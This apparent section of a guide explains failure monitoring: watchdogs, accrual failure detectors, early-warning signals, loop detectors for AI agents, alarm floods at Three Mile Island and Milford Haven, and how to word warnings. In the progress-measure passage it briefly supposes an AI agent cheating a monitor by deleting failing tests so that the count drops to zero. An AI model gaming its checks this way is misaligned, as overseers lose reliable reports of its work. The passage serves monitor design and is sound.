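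For one policy, the original detector scored 0.41, the improved one 0.54, and a rule that always predicts failure 0.73. For another policy, the scores were 0.75, 0.81 and 0.77. Always predicting failure does well on this measure because more than half of the runs failed, although such an alarm would be useless in practice. The detectors' scores are also averages over nine alarm thresholds, some of them poor choices. Still, the low scores for the first policy are a strong reason for caution about using such a detector outside the conditions in which it was set up. Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that the improved version may also perform worse under changes unlike those in its training.

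### When a wrong state looks ordinary

None of these methods can detect a wrong state if their measurements look normal. In the heating example, suppose the sensor has frozen at an ordinary value that the normal mode predicts half the time. The calculation then lowers the probability of the unknown mode from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 9,000, even though the system is in an unknown state. Similarly, if a robot confidently picked up the wrong one of two familiar cups, there would be no unfamiliar images or scattered movements to detect.

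Different indicators of a system's health can also conflict. On May 18, Remote Agent looked healthy in its telemetry, but the engine was still running when the plan required it to be off. A ground display that tracked the plan's progress showed some wrong conclusions because its designers had not allowed for missing data. When indicators conflict, it is worth checking what each one measures, since the conflict alone does not show which is right.

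Adding detectors can help a system catch more kinds of failure. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a monitor called Sentinel, which looks for erratic movements and separately uses a model that interprets images to judge whether the robot is making progress on its task. According to the paper, these two categories may not cover every failure, and raising an alarm whenever either detector fires may increase false alarms.

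A system can fail even when every component meets its specification. Kuhn and de Kleer describe such interaction faults in *Diagnosis with Incomplete Models*. A retry storm is similar, because the clients resend requests as designed and the server answers them as fast as it can. A program that assigns a mode to each component would have to classify them all as normal or blame a healthy one. Engineers could add harmful interactions to the model, but only the ones they already know about.

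## How can a monitor tell that the return is too slow?

A monitor that cannot identify a state can still measure how long it lasts. The simplest method is to start a timer and act if it runs out before there is any sign of recovery.

### Watchdogs, heartbeats and silence from Earth

A *watchdog* is a timer that a program must keep resetting. If the program gets stuck and the timer reaches zero, the watchdog takes a fixed action, usually a restart, without needing to identify what went wrong. NASA's *Redundant Verification of Critical Command Timing* (1997) describes a mission that planned an independent watchdog but did not have the resources to build it. Engineers had also written a patch for a defective countdown timer, but the patch was missing from the software they sent to the spacecraft. The thrusters kept firing after they should have shut down, which ended the mission.

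Heartbeats do a similar job between machines. A monitor on another machine treats the sender as possibly failed if no heartbeat arrives within a timeout. With either method, if a separate routine resets the watchdog or sends the heartbeat, the signals can continue while the main work is stuck, as in many of the partial failures that Lou and colleagues collected.

NASA's *Chapter 11*, a guide to onboard systems, describes a spacecraft's command-loss timer, which resets to a set value, such as a week, whenever the spacecraft receives a command from Earth. If the timer reaches zero, the software treats the receiver or another part of the command chain as failed and may switch to backup hardware. A command has to pass through the whole chain to reset the timer, so each reset is good evidence that the chain works. An expired timer is more ambiguous, because it would also run out if controllers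 sent nothing for that long.

### Slow or dead

The same ambiguity affects every timeout. *The φ Accrual Failure Detector* (Hayashibara, Défago and colleagues, 2004) restates the basic result that nobody can distinguish a crashed process from a very slow one in a network with no upper limit on message delays or on how slowly a computer may run. A short timeout detects crashes quickly but raises many false suspicions, while a long one raises fewer but takes longer to detect a real crash.

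Some detectors adjust the timeout to network conditions. They use the arrival times of recent heartbeats to estimate when the next one should arrive, then add a safety margin. The output is still either "trust" or "suspect", although some responses require more certainty than others.

An *accrual failure detector* instead reports a level of suspicion that rises as the silence continues. Hayashibara and colleagues give the example of a master program that hands out jobs to workers. At a low level of suspicion, the master stops sending new jobs to the silent worker. At a moderate level, it cancels that worker's unfinished jobs and gives them to others. At a high level, it removes the worker from its list and frees the resources. The early responses do little harm if the worker is only slow.

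Their detector calls the level φ. Akka's *PhiAccrualFailureDetector*, a software implementation of the method, gives the formula as

φ = −log₁₀(1 − F(t)),

where t is the time since the last heartbeat and F(t) is the share of ordinary gaps between heartbeats that are shorter than t. The detector estimates F by fitting a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, to recent gaps. If only one ordinary gap in ten lasts as long as the present silence, φ is 1. If only one in a thousand does, φ is 3.

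The table assumes that heartbeats arrive once a second on average. It shows how long a silence must last to reach each level on a steady network, where the gaps between heartbeats have a standard deviation of 0.2 seconds, and on an irregular one, where the standard deviation is 0.6 seconds.

| φ | Share of ordinary gaps this long | Steady network | Irregular network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1.26 seconds | 1.77 seconds |
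| 2 | 1% | 1.47 seconds | 2.40 seconds |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.62 seconds | 2.85 seconds |

The same threshold therefore allows more time where delays are normal. Hayashibara and colleagues tested the detector on a link between Japan and Switzerland, sending about ten heartbeats a second for a week. It performed as well as earlier adaptive detectors on the same data and let each application choose its own thresholds.

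But φ only measures how unusual the silence is, not the probability that the process has crashed, which also depends on how often crashes happen. The bell curve may also underestimate how often long delays occur, so φ could reach 3 more than once in a thousand gaps. And because the detector keeps updating the curve from recent gaps, φ could stay low during a gradual slowdown.

### Measuring the speed of recovery

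A system can answer every heartbeat while recovering more and more slowly from small disturbances. To detect this, a monitor has to measure the recovery itself. For small disturbances, a common model is

x(t) = x₀e^(−λt),

where x₀ is the initial distance from normal, x(t) is the distance after time t, and λ is the recovery rate. A larger λ means a faster return.

Suppose a server's response time jumps to 200 milliseconds above normal. With λ = 0.5 per minute, the excess falls to 5 percent of its initial size, or 10 milliseconds, in about 6 minutes. With λ = 0.05, the same fall takes about 60 minutes.

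The monitor can also estimate λ without waiting for a large disturbance. Small ones constantly affect the response time, and if the system recovers from them slowly, each reading resembles the one before it. In this model, the correlation between readings one minute apart is e^(−λ), which is 0.61 when λ is 0.5 per minute and 0.95 when λ is 0.05 per minute. Slow recovery also spreads the readings further from normal, because the effects of old disturbances remain when new ones arrive. If the disturbances stay the same, the variance is ten times as large at the lower rate.

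An hour of readings, one a minute, is enough to detect a change that large but not a small one. The standard error of a correlation of 0.61 estimated from 60 readings is about 0.10, so a rise from 0.61 to 0.70 could easily be chance.

### Slowing down before a collapse

In many systems, recovery slows as a tipping point approaches, because the forces that return the system to normal weaken relative to those that push it away. This is called *critical slowing down*. At the tipping point of the simple model, λ reaches zero and small disturbances no longer fade.

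A server without retries recovers more slowly as it loses spare capacity, even though its backlog shrinks linearly rather than exponentially. If it can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 700, it has spare capacity for 300 a second and clears a backlog of 1,000 requests in 3.3 seconds. Clearing the same backlog takes 10 seconds if it receives 900 requests a second, and 100 seconds if it receives 990.

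In *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (2009), Scheffer and colleagues proposed that slower recovery, rising correlation and rising variance could warn of sudden shifts in systems as different as ecosystems, financial markets and the climate. A monitor could look for these signs without a detailed model of the system.

Drake and Griffen tested the idea on laboratory populations of water fleas in *Early warning signals of extinction in deteriorating environments* (2010). They gradually reduced the food of some populations and kept conditions constant for others. Statistical signs of slowing appeared as early as 110 days, or about eight generations, before the tipping point at which extinction became almost certain. This is strong evidence that slowing can precede a tipping point in a living system. However, the researchers could compare the declining populations with healthy ones,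 and the operator of a single machine often has no healthy counterpart to compare it with.

The warning works only if the system approaches the tipping point gradually. Scheffer and colleagues acknowledge that a rare, extreme event can push a system into another state without slowing it first. In Huang and colleagues' database test, one extra second of lost processor time made the difference between recovery and collapse, and measurements taken beforehand could not have shown which would follow.

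False alarms are also possible. If disturbances become smoother, for example because customer demand now rises and falls over hours instead of seconds, the correlation between readings can rise even though the system recovers as well as before. A high recovery rate is reassuring only if the system is returning to a useful mode, because a collapsed system may also return quickly to its collapsed state after a small improvement.

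### Setting a recovery deadline

After a disturbance, a monitor needs a *recovery deadline*, the time at which it stops waiting for the system to return by itself. Operators can set this deadline from records of past recoveries. They first have to define when a recovery ends, such as after ten minutes of normal response times, so that the recorded times are comparable.

Suppose there are records of 19 comparable recoveries, the longest of which took 75 minutes. If the next recovery is of the same kind, it has a 1 in 20 chance of being the longest of all 20, because it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. A deadline of 75 minutes would therefore cause a false alarm in about 5 percent of ordinary recoveries. With 99 records, a deadline set at the fifth-longest time would give the same rate and depend less on one extreme case.

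The records need some care:

- Recoveries that operators interrupted belong in them. If someone restarted a server after 30 minutes, the unaided recovery would have taken at least 30 minutes, and possibly forever. Leaving such cases out makes the system look faster than it is.
- The starting point matters. In the exponential model with λ = 0.5 per minute, a disturbance ten times as large takes 4.6 minutes longer to reach the same final level.
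- Conditions change. A deadline from last year's records may be wrong for a system that now has twice as many customers.

A system can miss the deadline without having collapsed. Suppose one disturbance in ten ends in collapse, and 5 percent of the others take longer than 75 minutes to recover. When the deadline passes, the probability of collapse is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05), or 69 percent. If only one disturbance in a hundred ends in collapse, the probability is 17 percent, and a quick check is more sensible than a disruptive restart.

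The records show how long recovery usually takes, but not how long it is safe to wait. If the pipes in an unheated building will freeze in five hours, and an engineer needs two hours to arrive and one to make the repair, the monitor has to raise the alarm within two hours. Many successful recoveries may take longer than that, in which case the owner has to accept more false alarms.

By measuring the rate, a monitor can also detect a slow return before the deadline. With λ = 0.5 per minute, a disturbance should fall to 37 percent of its initial size within two minutes. If 90 percent remains by then, the rate is closer to 0.05 per minute, which is a reason to intervene long before the hour is up. One noisy reading could produce the same result, so it is better to use several.

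### Activity is not progress

How well a deadline works depends on what the monitor measures. During a retry storm, a server's processor load and count of completed requests both look healthy, even though hardly any of the work is useful. A *progress measure* is a quantity that must keep changing in one direction if the system is really recovering or finishing its task.

| System | Sign of activity | Better progress measure |
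|---|---|---|
| Overloaded server | Requests processed | Answers that arrive before the client's timeout |
| AWS's server manager during the 2025 outage | Attempts to renew leases | Servers with a valid lease |
| Cold building | Hours the boiler has run | Distance of the rooms from 20 °C |
| AI agent repairing a program | Commands run and text written | Required tests that still fail |

The items in the middle column can all grow without limit while nothing improves, and retries make some of them grow faster.

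Engineers can combine a progress measure with a watchdog by resetting the timer only when the measure reaches a new best value. Suppose the number of an agent's failing tests falls from 12 to 9, rises to 11, and falls back to 9. Only the first drop resets the timer. If the monitor reset the timer after every improvement, an agent that kept breaking and repairing the same two tests could continue indefinitely.

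This can be too strict, because some useful work makes the measure worse for a while. For example, repairing a program so that it starts may reveal 20 more failures. An agent can also cheat a progress measure. If it deletes the failing tests, the number of failing tests drops to zero, so the monitor should use a fixed set of tests that the agent cannot edit.

### Loop detection rules for AI agents

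Many of an agent's tasks have no convenient count of remaining work. An agent looking for the cause of a fault may make no visible progress until it finds the answer. Developers therefore often look for signs that it is *not* progressing, usually repetition. Three rules are common:

- **Repetition within a window.** The same action appears at least r times among the last w actions. zeptoclaw, a small personal assistant program, keeps eight actions and sets the threshold at three.
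- **Alternation.** The actions follow the pattern A, B, A, B. OpenHands' *Stuck Detector*, part of a toolkit for building agents, requires at least six cycles in which the same two actions bring the same two results.
- **Unchanged state.** The agent acts, but what it observes stays the same for k steps. In zeptoclaw, k is three screens in a row. It compares hashes, short codes computed from the contents of each screen.

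Other rules cover longer patterns. In experiments with a mechanical puzzle, *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026) counts a sequence of three or more actions as a loop if it appears twice in one attempt. Success rates were lower where a larger share of attempts contained loops (correlation −0.69). The loops may not have caused the failures, since a difficult puzzle could produce both.

Repetition alone is also weak evidence that an agent is stuck. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) counts a loop whenever an agent repeats an earlier tool call and gets exactly the same result. On average across six models, 59.5 percent of runs with such a loop failed, compared with 33.4 percent of runs without one. About 40 percent of the looping runs still succeeded, and a monitor that stopped an agent at its first repeat would have ended many of them. OpenHands treats an agent as stuck only after four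 identical actions and results, or three if the action keeps producing an error.

Some programs respond in stages instead of using a single threshold. By default, OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, records the second repeat, blocks the third and stops the run at the sixth. This resembles the rising suspicion level of an accrual detector, although the level here is only a count of repeats.

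### What counts as the same action

How a monitor defines a repeated call can matter more than how many repeats it allows. The harness (the software that runs the model and its tools) in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) adds a reminder after five consecutive calls to the same tool with byte-identical arguments. Any difference resets the count. An agent that reads a long file one part at a time therefore correctly gets no reminder, but neither does one that searches for "boiler does not start", then "boiler won't start", then "boiler fails to start", and gets the same useless page each time.

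OpenRouter's *Doom Loop Detection* has the same gap, since changed inputs reset its count. It still catches an agent that uses other tools between the repeats, and it counts five identical calls made at once as one, because the model had not yet seen the result. OpenHands compares the agent's stated thoughts as well as its actions, so an agent that repeats a command but explains it differently each time may not trigger that rule.

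A looser comparison catches some of these cases. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) flags reasoning as stagnant if two consecutive steps have a Jaccard similarity above 75 percent. For words, this is the number of distinct words the two steps share divided by the number of distinct words across both. The check works when an agent nearly copies itself, but it can miss paraphrases. "The test fails because the file is missing" and "The file is absent so the test cannot pass" mean the same thing but share only 4 of 11 words, or 36 percent.

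*CANDID* (2026), a system for agents that operate a computer by mouse and keyboard, treats clicks close to each other as the same action. This lets it catch an agent that alternates between two points a few pixels apart. When it looks for cycles, it compares all actions except clicks, typing and key presses by their general type only. An agent that scrolls down a long list and opens each entry from the same place on the screen could therefore look stuck while doing what its user asked.

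*Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to detect loops by meaning. The model compares two consecutive groups of steps and judges whether the later group repeats the earlier one without observable progress, considering the steps' purpose and results as well as their wording. This could catch the reworded boiler searches, but the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of candidate groups. In 20 sample runs, checking for loops took about 85 seconds per run, longer than checking for any of the other nine kinds of failure. The judgment can also be wrong. On the paper's own test set, the complete system identified the kind of failure correctly less than half the time, though the paper gives no separate figure for loops.

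The rule for an unchanged state doesn't depend on how the agent words what it writes. Bi and colleagues describe a web-browsing agent that kept clicking the same page and seeing the same view. A monitor could have detected this without interpreting the agent's reasoning. But an exact comparison of screens could miss this kind of repetition if the page contained a clock or a changing advertisement.

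A monitor can detect a loop by comparing only the parts of the state that matter. *Stop Going in Circles* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) counts pairs of a state and an action, since repeating an action can be useful once the state has changed. Its description of the state includes features such as the agent's location, what it is carrying and which actions are possible, but omits the step number and the growing history, which change even in a loop. In one simulated household task, a fast decision model had to put a cooled tomato in a microwave. It had stored the tomato without cooling it and kept examining, opening and closing the microwave. The monitor blocked the third attempt to examine the microwave in the same state, and a language model took over for two steps. The decision model then finished the task at step 34.

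This method depends on someone choosing the right parts of the state to describe. Useful work looks like a loop if the description leaves out an important change, and a real loop is missed if an irrelevant detail makes each repetition look like a new situation.

Legitimate waiting is the hardest case for all these rules. An agent that starts a long job and checks its status repeats the same action, gets the same answer and changes nothing else. PraisonAI, another agent toolkit, has a rule for repeated checks without progress, such as a job that returns "pending" ten times. The job may be stuck, or it may need another five minutes. More repetitions cannot show which is true, but a recovery deadline based on how long similar jobs have taken can help. Developers could also provide a tool that waits for the job to finish, so the agent makes one call instead of ten.

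### Finding endless loops before they run

A loop detector can act only after an agent has started repeating itself. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) looked for programs in which nothing guarantees that an agent will stop. It defines an *infinite agentic loop* as a feedback path that keeps triggering model calls, tools or other agents without an effective limit.

Such a path may not look like a loop in the code. One function may call a model, the model's answer may select a tool, and a framework (ready-made software for building agents) may send the tool's result back to the model. The researchers' program, IAL-Scan, reconstructs these connections without running the agent:

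1. It translates the code into a common description of model calls, tool calls, stored messages, exits and limits. This includes connections that the framework makes behind the scenes.
2. It turns the description into a graph and finds the groups of points that can all reach one another. Execution can go round such a group repeatedly.
3. It keeps the groups that an agent can enter and that can repeat costly calls or make the stored history grow. It drops ordinary loops, such as those that read a file page by page.
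4. It checks whether a limit covers the whole path. A limit on an inner step does not count if an outer loop can keep restarting that step. An exit that depends on the model's answer does not count either.
5. A language model examines the remaining candidates and removes those that seem harmless.

One confirmed case was a virtual assistant published by NVIDIA. If the model returned an empty answer, the program added the message "Respond with a real output." and called the model again. The program had no limit on the number of attempts, and each attempt made the message history longer.

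Hou and colleagues applied IAL-Scan to 6,549 public projects containing 33.4 million lines of Python code. The first four steps gave 340 candidates in 264 projects, and the language model reduced these to 74. Two researchers independently reviewed each of the 74 and confirmed 68 failures in 47 projects, so 91.9 percent of the reports were correct.

| Pattern without an effective limit | Failures | Projects |
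|---|---|---|
| Retrying after an error or a rejected answer | 17 | 10 |
| Repeated tool calls | 16 | 11 |
| Conversation between several agents | 14 | 13 |
| Cycle in a workflow | 9 | 8 |
| Messages that re-enter the agent | 7 | 2 |
| Delegation, evaluation or repeated agent runs | 5 | 4 |

In the six false alarms, a limit existed but was hard to find, for example because the program relied on a framework's default of three iterations.

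The 47 projects are 0.7 percent of those examined, but this is probably an underestimate. The researchers also ran two general language-model methods on the 264 projects with candidates and found seven failures that IAL-Scan had missed. They did not run these methods on the other 6,285 projects. The language model's filtering also varied between runs. In three runs on the same 340 candidates, it kept 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed failures.

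The count covers programs that could loop forever, whether or not they ever have. In the NVIDIA example, the model may nearly always give a usable answer on the second attempt. Hou and colleagues also excluded failures to make progress that can't be seen in the code, so their method would not flag an agent that repeats a useless search inside a properly limited loop.

They recommend limits on turns, retries, time and the size of the message history. These limits work like a watchdog timer that nothing can reset. They stop a loop from running indefinitely, but they can also stop an agent that is making slow progress, and they give no warning before they are reached. Without a loop detector, the decision model with the tomato used all 100 of its permitted steps.

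## When should a warning be raised, and what should it say?

A monitor that detects a slow recovery still needs a threshold for raising a warning. It can err by warning when nothing is wrong or by failing to warn when something is. The right threshold depends on how much harm each error does.

### The warning threshold

Let F be the cost of a false alarm, M the cost of a missed failure and p the probability that the system has failed. Assume for now that a warning averts the whole loss. Warning then costs (1 − p) × F on average, because it wastes F whenever nothing is wrong. Silence costs p × M on average. Warning is cheaper when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to

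p > F / (F + M).

Suppose a false alarm costs $200, for sending a heating engineer to a building where nothing is wrong, and a missed failure costs $9,800 in burst pipes. A warning is then worth raising when the probability of failure is at least 200 / (200 + 9,800), or 2 percent. At that probability, 49 of every 50 visits are unnecessary, but the $9,800 saved by the other visit covers their cost.

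If a warning averts only a share s of the loss, the threshold becomes F / (F + sM). With s at one half, the engineer's visit is worthwhile only above 3.9 percent. The share usually shrinks the longer the warning is delayed. In the earlier example of an unheated building, a call after the first two hours would come too late to save the pipes. A warning delayed until the problem is certain may therefore be of little use.

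The rule also needs a reliable estimate of p. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines two properties of an AI agent's stated confidence that also matter for a monitor. *Calibration* means that stated confidence matches the actual success rate, so that tasks with 80 percent confidence succeed 80 percent of the time. *Discrimination* means that the confidence figures separate successes from failures. If one hour in 1,000 contains a failure, a monitor that reports 0.1 percent every hour is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't discriminate and never reaches the 2 percent threshold. A monitor that ranks the hours correctly but reports 1 percent when the true probability is 4 percent also fails to warn when it should.

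### Why most warnings can be false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if the failure is rare. Suppose one interval in 1,000 contains a collapse, and a detector catches 99 percent of collapses and wrongly flags 1 percent of normal intervals. Out of 100,000 intervals, 100 contain a collapse, and the detector catches 99 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 normal intervals. Only 99 of the 1,098 warnings, or 9 percent, are real.

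| Intervals with a collapse | Collapses caught | Normal intervals flagged | Warnings that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 1% | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100% | 1% | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 0.1% | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 0.1% | 47% |
| 1 in 100 | 99% | 1% | 50% |

Catching the last 1 percent of collapses barely changes the share of warnings that are real, whereas reducing false alarms tenfold raises that share to half. One way to reduce them is to warn only when a second detector agrees. If the second detector is equally accurate and its errors are independent of the first's, 91 percent of the joint warnings are real, and the pair still catches 98 percent of collapses.

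A reading that hovers around its limit can set off the same alarm again and again, which engineers call chattering. To reduce it, they can add a delay or a *deadband*, which is a gap between the level that starts the alarm and the level that clears it. For example, a frost alarm that starts at 5 °C might clear only at 6 °C.

By the cost rule, a detector is worth having in the heating example even if only 9 percent of its warnings are real, because that is well above the 2 percent threshold. If each interval is an hour, the building gets a false alarm about every four days and a real one about every six weeks. But the rule treats F as a fixed cost, although each false alarm can also change how people respond to the next warning.

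### How people respond to false alarms

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability*, studied how often people responded to alarms that were sometimes false. About 90 percent of participants responded roughly as often as they expected an alarm to be true. The other 10 percent responded to nearly all of the alarms or nearly none.

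Matching is a poor strategy under the cost rule. It is best to answer every alarm if the chance that it is real exceeds the threshold, and none otherwise. When 9 percent of alarms are real, someone who matches that rate answers 9 percent of all alarms and, without other information, 9 percent of the real ones. The detector and the person together therefore catch only about 9 percent of collapses, even though the detector alone catches 99 percent.

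This can make a less sensitive detector the better choice. The fourth detector in the table misses ten times as many collapses as the first, but 47 percent of its warnings are real. A person who responds to warnings at that same rate would respond to about 43 percent of all collapses, nearly five times as many as with the first. These figures are only a rough guide to how operators in a real plant would behave, because operators can check other instruments before deciding and have more to lose than participants in an experiment.

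IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), written for chemical plants and similar sites, warns that operators who get too many irrelevant alarms stop believing them and form a habit of ignoring them. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* quotes an account of an Esso site where operators had to deal with at least three or four hundred alarms a day. During one incident, investigators counted 8,500 in a 12-hour shift, or about 12 a minute.

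### Three Mile Island and Milford Haven

An *alarm flood* is a period in which alarms arrive faster than an operator can deal with them. These alarms may all be correct. One disturbance can push dozens of measurements past their limits, and the operator then gets alarms for the cause and all its effects at about the same time.

On March 28, 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped from the reactor. A light on the control panel showed that the power used to open the valve was off, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and that the control room had no system for suppressing the unimportant ones. One operator, Faust, told the Commission he would have liked to throw away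 the alarm panel because it gave them no useful information.

The panel did not directly show the most important fact, that the cooling water was turning into steam. It showed the water's pressure and temperature, and the operators would have had to work this out from those readings while the alarms continued. Instead, they cut back the emergency cooling. The Commission agreed that the accident would have remained relatively insignificant if they had not.

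The alarms were of little use even before the accident. A shift supervisor testified to the President's Commission that the control room had never had fewer than 52 alarms lit. Besides the alarms, the Commission blamed poor training, confusing procedures and a failure to learn from earlier incidents. Thirteen months before the accident, a senior engineer at the reactor's supplier had noted that operators in a similar accident mistakenly turned off the emergency cooling. He urged the company to send operators clear instructions, but no new instructions followed.

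An explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on July 24, 1994 followed about five hours of alarms, according to *Why is alarm management an issue?*, a page by Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE. The operators could not see that flammable liquid was filling a vessel and had no way out. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* lists among the causes a control valve that was shut when the control system showed it as open. The screens gave no overview of the process, and staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. The two operators received 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, one every 2.4 seconds, according to HSE's information sheet *Better Alarm Handling* (2000).

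In both accidents, the operators had plenty of data but no clear indication of whether the plant was returning to a known mode. A short display showing how far the water was from boiling, or how much liquid was entering and leaving the vessel, would probably have been more useful than extra alarms.

### What alarm standards ask for

Software has made floods of alarms more likely. ABB's *Alarm Management* (2021), a presentation by an engineering company, explains that until the 1970s each alarm took up space on a physical panel and engineers had to justify adding one. Now they can add an alarm with a click, so control systems also raise alarms for ordinary events such as a pump stopping.

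The main international standard, IEC 62682, defines an alarm as a signal of an abnormal condition "requiring a timely response", so a signal that nobody needs to act on is not an alarm. HSE advises that every alarm should have a defined response and leave enough time to carry it out.

The IChemE Safety Centre collected numerical targets from IEC 62682, its American counterpart ISA-18.2 and EEMUA 191, an industry guide first published in 1999:

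| Measure | Target |
|---|---|
| Average rate for each operator console | About 1 alarm in 10 minutes |
| Highest number in any 10 minutes | 10 |
| Time in flood (more than 10 alarms in 10 minutes) | Less than 1% |
| Alarms still lit after a long period, such as a day | Fewer than 5 (IEC and ISA) or 10 (EEMUA) |
| Priorities of the alarms that sound | About 80% low, 15% medium, 5% high |

The average rate is based on an estimate that an operator needs ten minutes to assess a problem, correct it and see the process respond. At this rate, a 12-hour shift has 72 alarms, compared with 8,500 in the Esso shift. The IChemE Safety Centre notes that the targets suit large plants with a central control room and that other sites should adjust them.

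An alarm's priority depends on how serious the consequences are and how long the operator has to respond. High priority is useful only if it is rare. If 5 percent of 144 daily alarms are high priority, that is about seven a day.

A refinery could have a day like the one at Milford Haven and still easily meet the annual flood target, because five hours of flooding is less than 0.06 percent of a year. It would, however, exceed the limit on the highest number of alarms in ten minutes.

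These numbers are also not mandatory. IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (second edition, 2022) sets requirements for response procedures and for monitoring the alarm system, but it labels its summary of performance measures "recommended" and its priority distribution an "example". EEMUA 191 is guidance and sets no requirements.

Some evidence suggests that reviewing alarms helps. ABB reports that a gas plant in Egypt reduced its alarm rate from 400 per ten minutes to 8, which was still well above the target average, and that shutdowns fell from 25 a year to 6. ABB sells such reviews, and it gives no comparison with a similar plant, so other changes may account for part of the improvement.

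A review cannot prevent every alarm flood. The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate's *Principles for alarm systems design* calls for a selection of "key alarms", including all important safety-related alarms, presented so that operators can still use them during an overload.

### Notice, demand and automatic response

A monitor can respond in ways that fall between silence and a full alarm. Each response has its own cost when it is unnecessary, and therefore its own threshold. The figures below again assume that a missed failure costs $9,800 and that each response would prevent the whole loss.

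| Level | Response | Cost if unnecessary | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | The caretaker gets a message to read later | $10 | 0.1% |
| Demand for action | An engineer gets a call and has to answer | $200 | 2% |
| Automatic response | The controller shuts off the water and drains the pipes | $2,450 | 20% |

The assumption makes the notice look more effective than it may be, since a message the caretaker doesn't read until evening may prevent very little damage. The table also compares each response only with doing nothing. If an engineer answers in time, draining the pipes costs more and prevents no further damage. So even at a probability well above 20 percent, the controller should first demand action and drain the pipes only if nobody answers.

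The time limit for answering a warning depends on how long remains before damage and how long a repair takes. Suppose it is 9:00, and the coldest pipe is at 5 °C and cooling by 1 °C an hour, so it may freeze at 14:00. An engineer needs three hours to arrive and repair the heating. The monitor calls the engineer at 9:00 and a second person at 9:15 if nobody has answered. If there is still no answer by 11:00, it is too late to finish the repair in time, so the controller drains the pipes.

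A fixed temperature alarm could miss this deadline. If the pipe were cooling by 2 °C an hour, an alarm at 5 °C would leave two and a half hours for a three-hour job. An alarm based on the predicted time until damage is better than one based on temperature alone.

When an operator acknowledges a warning, the monitor should pause the countdown, not cancel it. On a typical alarm panel, acknowledging an alarm silences the sound and stops the light from blinking, whether or not the operator does anything about the problem. During a flood of alarms, operators may acknowledge them just to stop the noise. The monitor should start a second timer after the acknowledgement and repeat the warning unless a progress measure, such as pipe temperature, begins to improve.

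Engineers don't assume that a person will always respond correctly. Instrumentation Tools' *Alarm system management procedures*, a forum post about British practice, says that if a plant relies on an alarm failing less than one time in ten, the alarm and its operator together count as a safety-related system and must meet a formal reliability standard. Automatic responses can also act on false alarms, as the AWS health checker did when it removed working servers. The high threshold in the table accounts for that risk.

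### What to include when the cause is unknown

An alarm for an unknown state can still follow the principle that every alarm should have a defined response. Nobody can prescribe a repair for a fault that nobody has identified, but the response can instead be to check a reading, keep the system from getting worse or call someone with more expertise. The recipient needs enough information to choose between these.

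"Heating fault" would not be enough. A useful warning about the cold building might contain:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| What the monitor observes | The coldest pipe is at 5 °C, down from 7 °C. The boiler has started seven times and stopped within ten minutes each time. |
| How long it has lasted | Since 7:00, two hours ago |
| What has been tried | The controller restarted at 8:10, with no improvement |
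| What will happen next, and by when | The pipe may freeze at about 14:00. If nobody answers by 11:00, the controller will drain the pipes. |

A warning should keep observations separate from explanations. "The boiler stopped within ten minutes" is an observation, but "the boiler is faulty" is a guess, and a wrong one here, because the controller's program is cancelling the starts. The warning should also distinguish a command from its result. At Three Mile Island, a light showed that a valve had been ordered to close, but the valve was still open.

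The duration helps the recipient judge whether to wait. Two hours without warming is alarming if this boiler normally heats the building in one, but not if it normally needs three. The list of attempts helps the recipient avoid repeating a remedy that has already failed. It can also prevent harm, since each further attempt in a retry storm adds to the load.

The last part gives the recipient a choice with a deadline. An engineer who is two hours away can see that leaving at 10:00 is early enough but 13:00 is too late. This part also keeps anyone working on the pipes from being surprised when the controller opens the drain.

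The monitor can also include an estimate of the probability if that estimate is calibrated. Stating that the cause is unknown is useful too, because the recipient then knows not to expect the standard repair to work. Dividing attention among many warnings that arrive together is a separate problem, as is an AI agent's decision to ask for help with its own task.

### Warnings for other machines

Some warnings are for programs, which can respond in milliseconds but only to signals their designers planned for. An overloaded web server can refuse a request with the code 503 ("service unavailable") or 429 ("too many requests"). It can also add a Retry-After field that specifies how long the client should wait.

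Such signals can break the feedback in a retry storm. In the earlier example, if clients stopped retrying when signalled, the load would fall from 1,400 requests a second to the normal 700, below the server's capacity of 1,000.

Refusing a request also takes some work. If a refusal takes a tenth as much as an answer, the server can answer about 955 of the 1,400 requests each second and refuse the other 445. If it tells all the refused clients to wait exactly 30 seconds, then half a minute later 445 retries a second arrive on top of the normal 700 requests, again more than the server can handle. If the refusals last ten seconds and the server spreads the 4,450 retries over a minute, they add only about 74 a second.

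The signal works only if clients follow it, and a badly written client may respond to a refusal by retrying immediately. Operators therefore also need a way to block excess requests before they reach the server. The signal must also be clear, unlike the invalid responses that caused the AWS support website to behave incorrectly in 2025.

A warning should not depend on the system whose failure it reports. In February 2017, AWS could not update its public status page during an outage of S3, its storage service, because the program for editing the page depended on S3. AWS posted updates on Twitter instead. A heating controller that sends alarms through the building's internet connection has the same weakness, because a power cut can stop both the boiler and the router. A battery and a mobile connection would let the controller send the alarm during a power cut.

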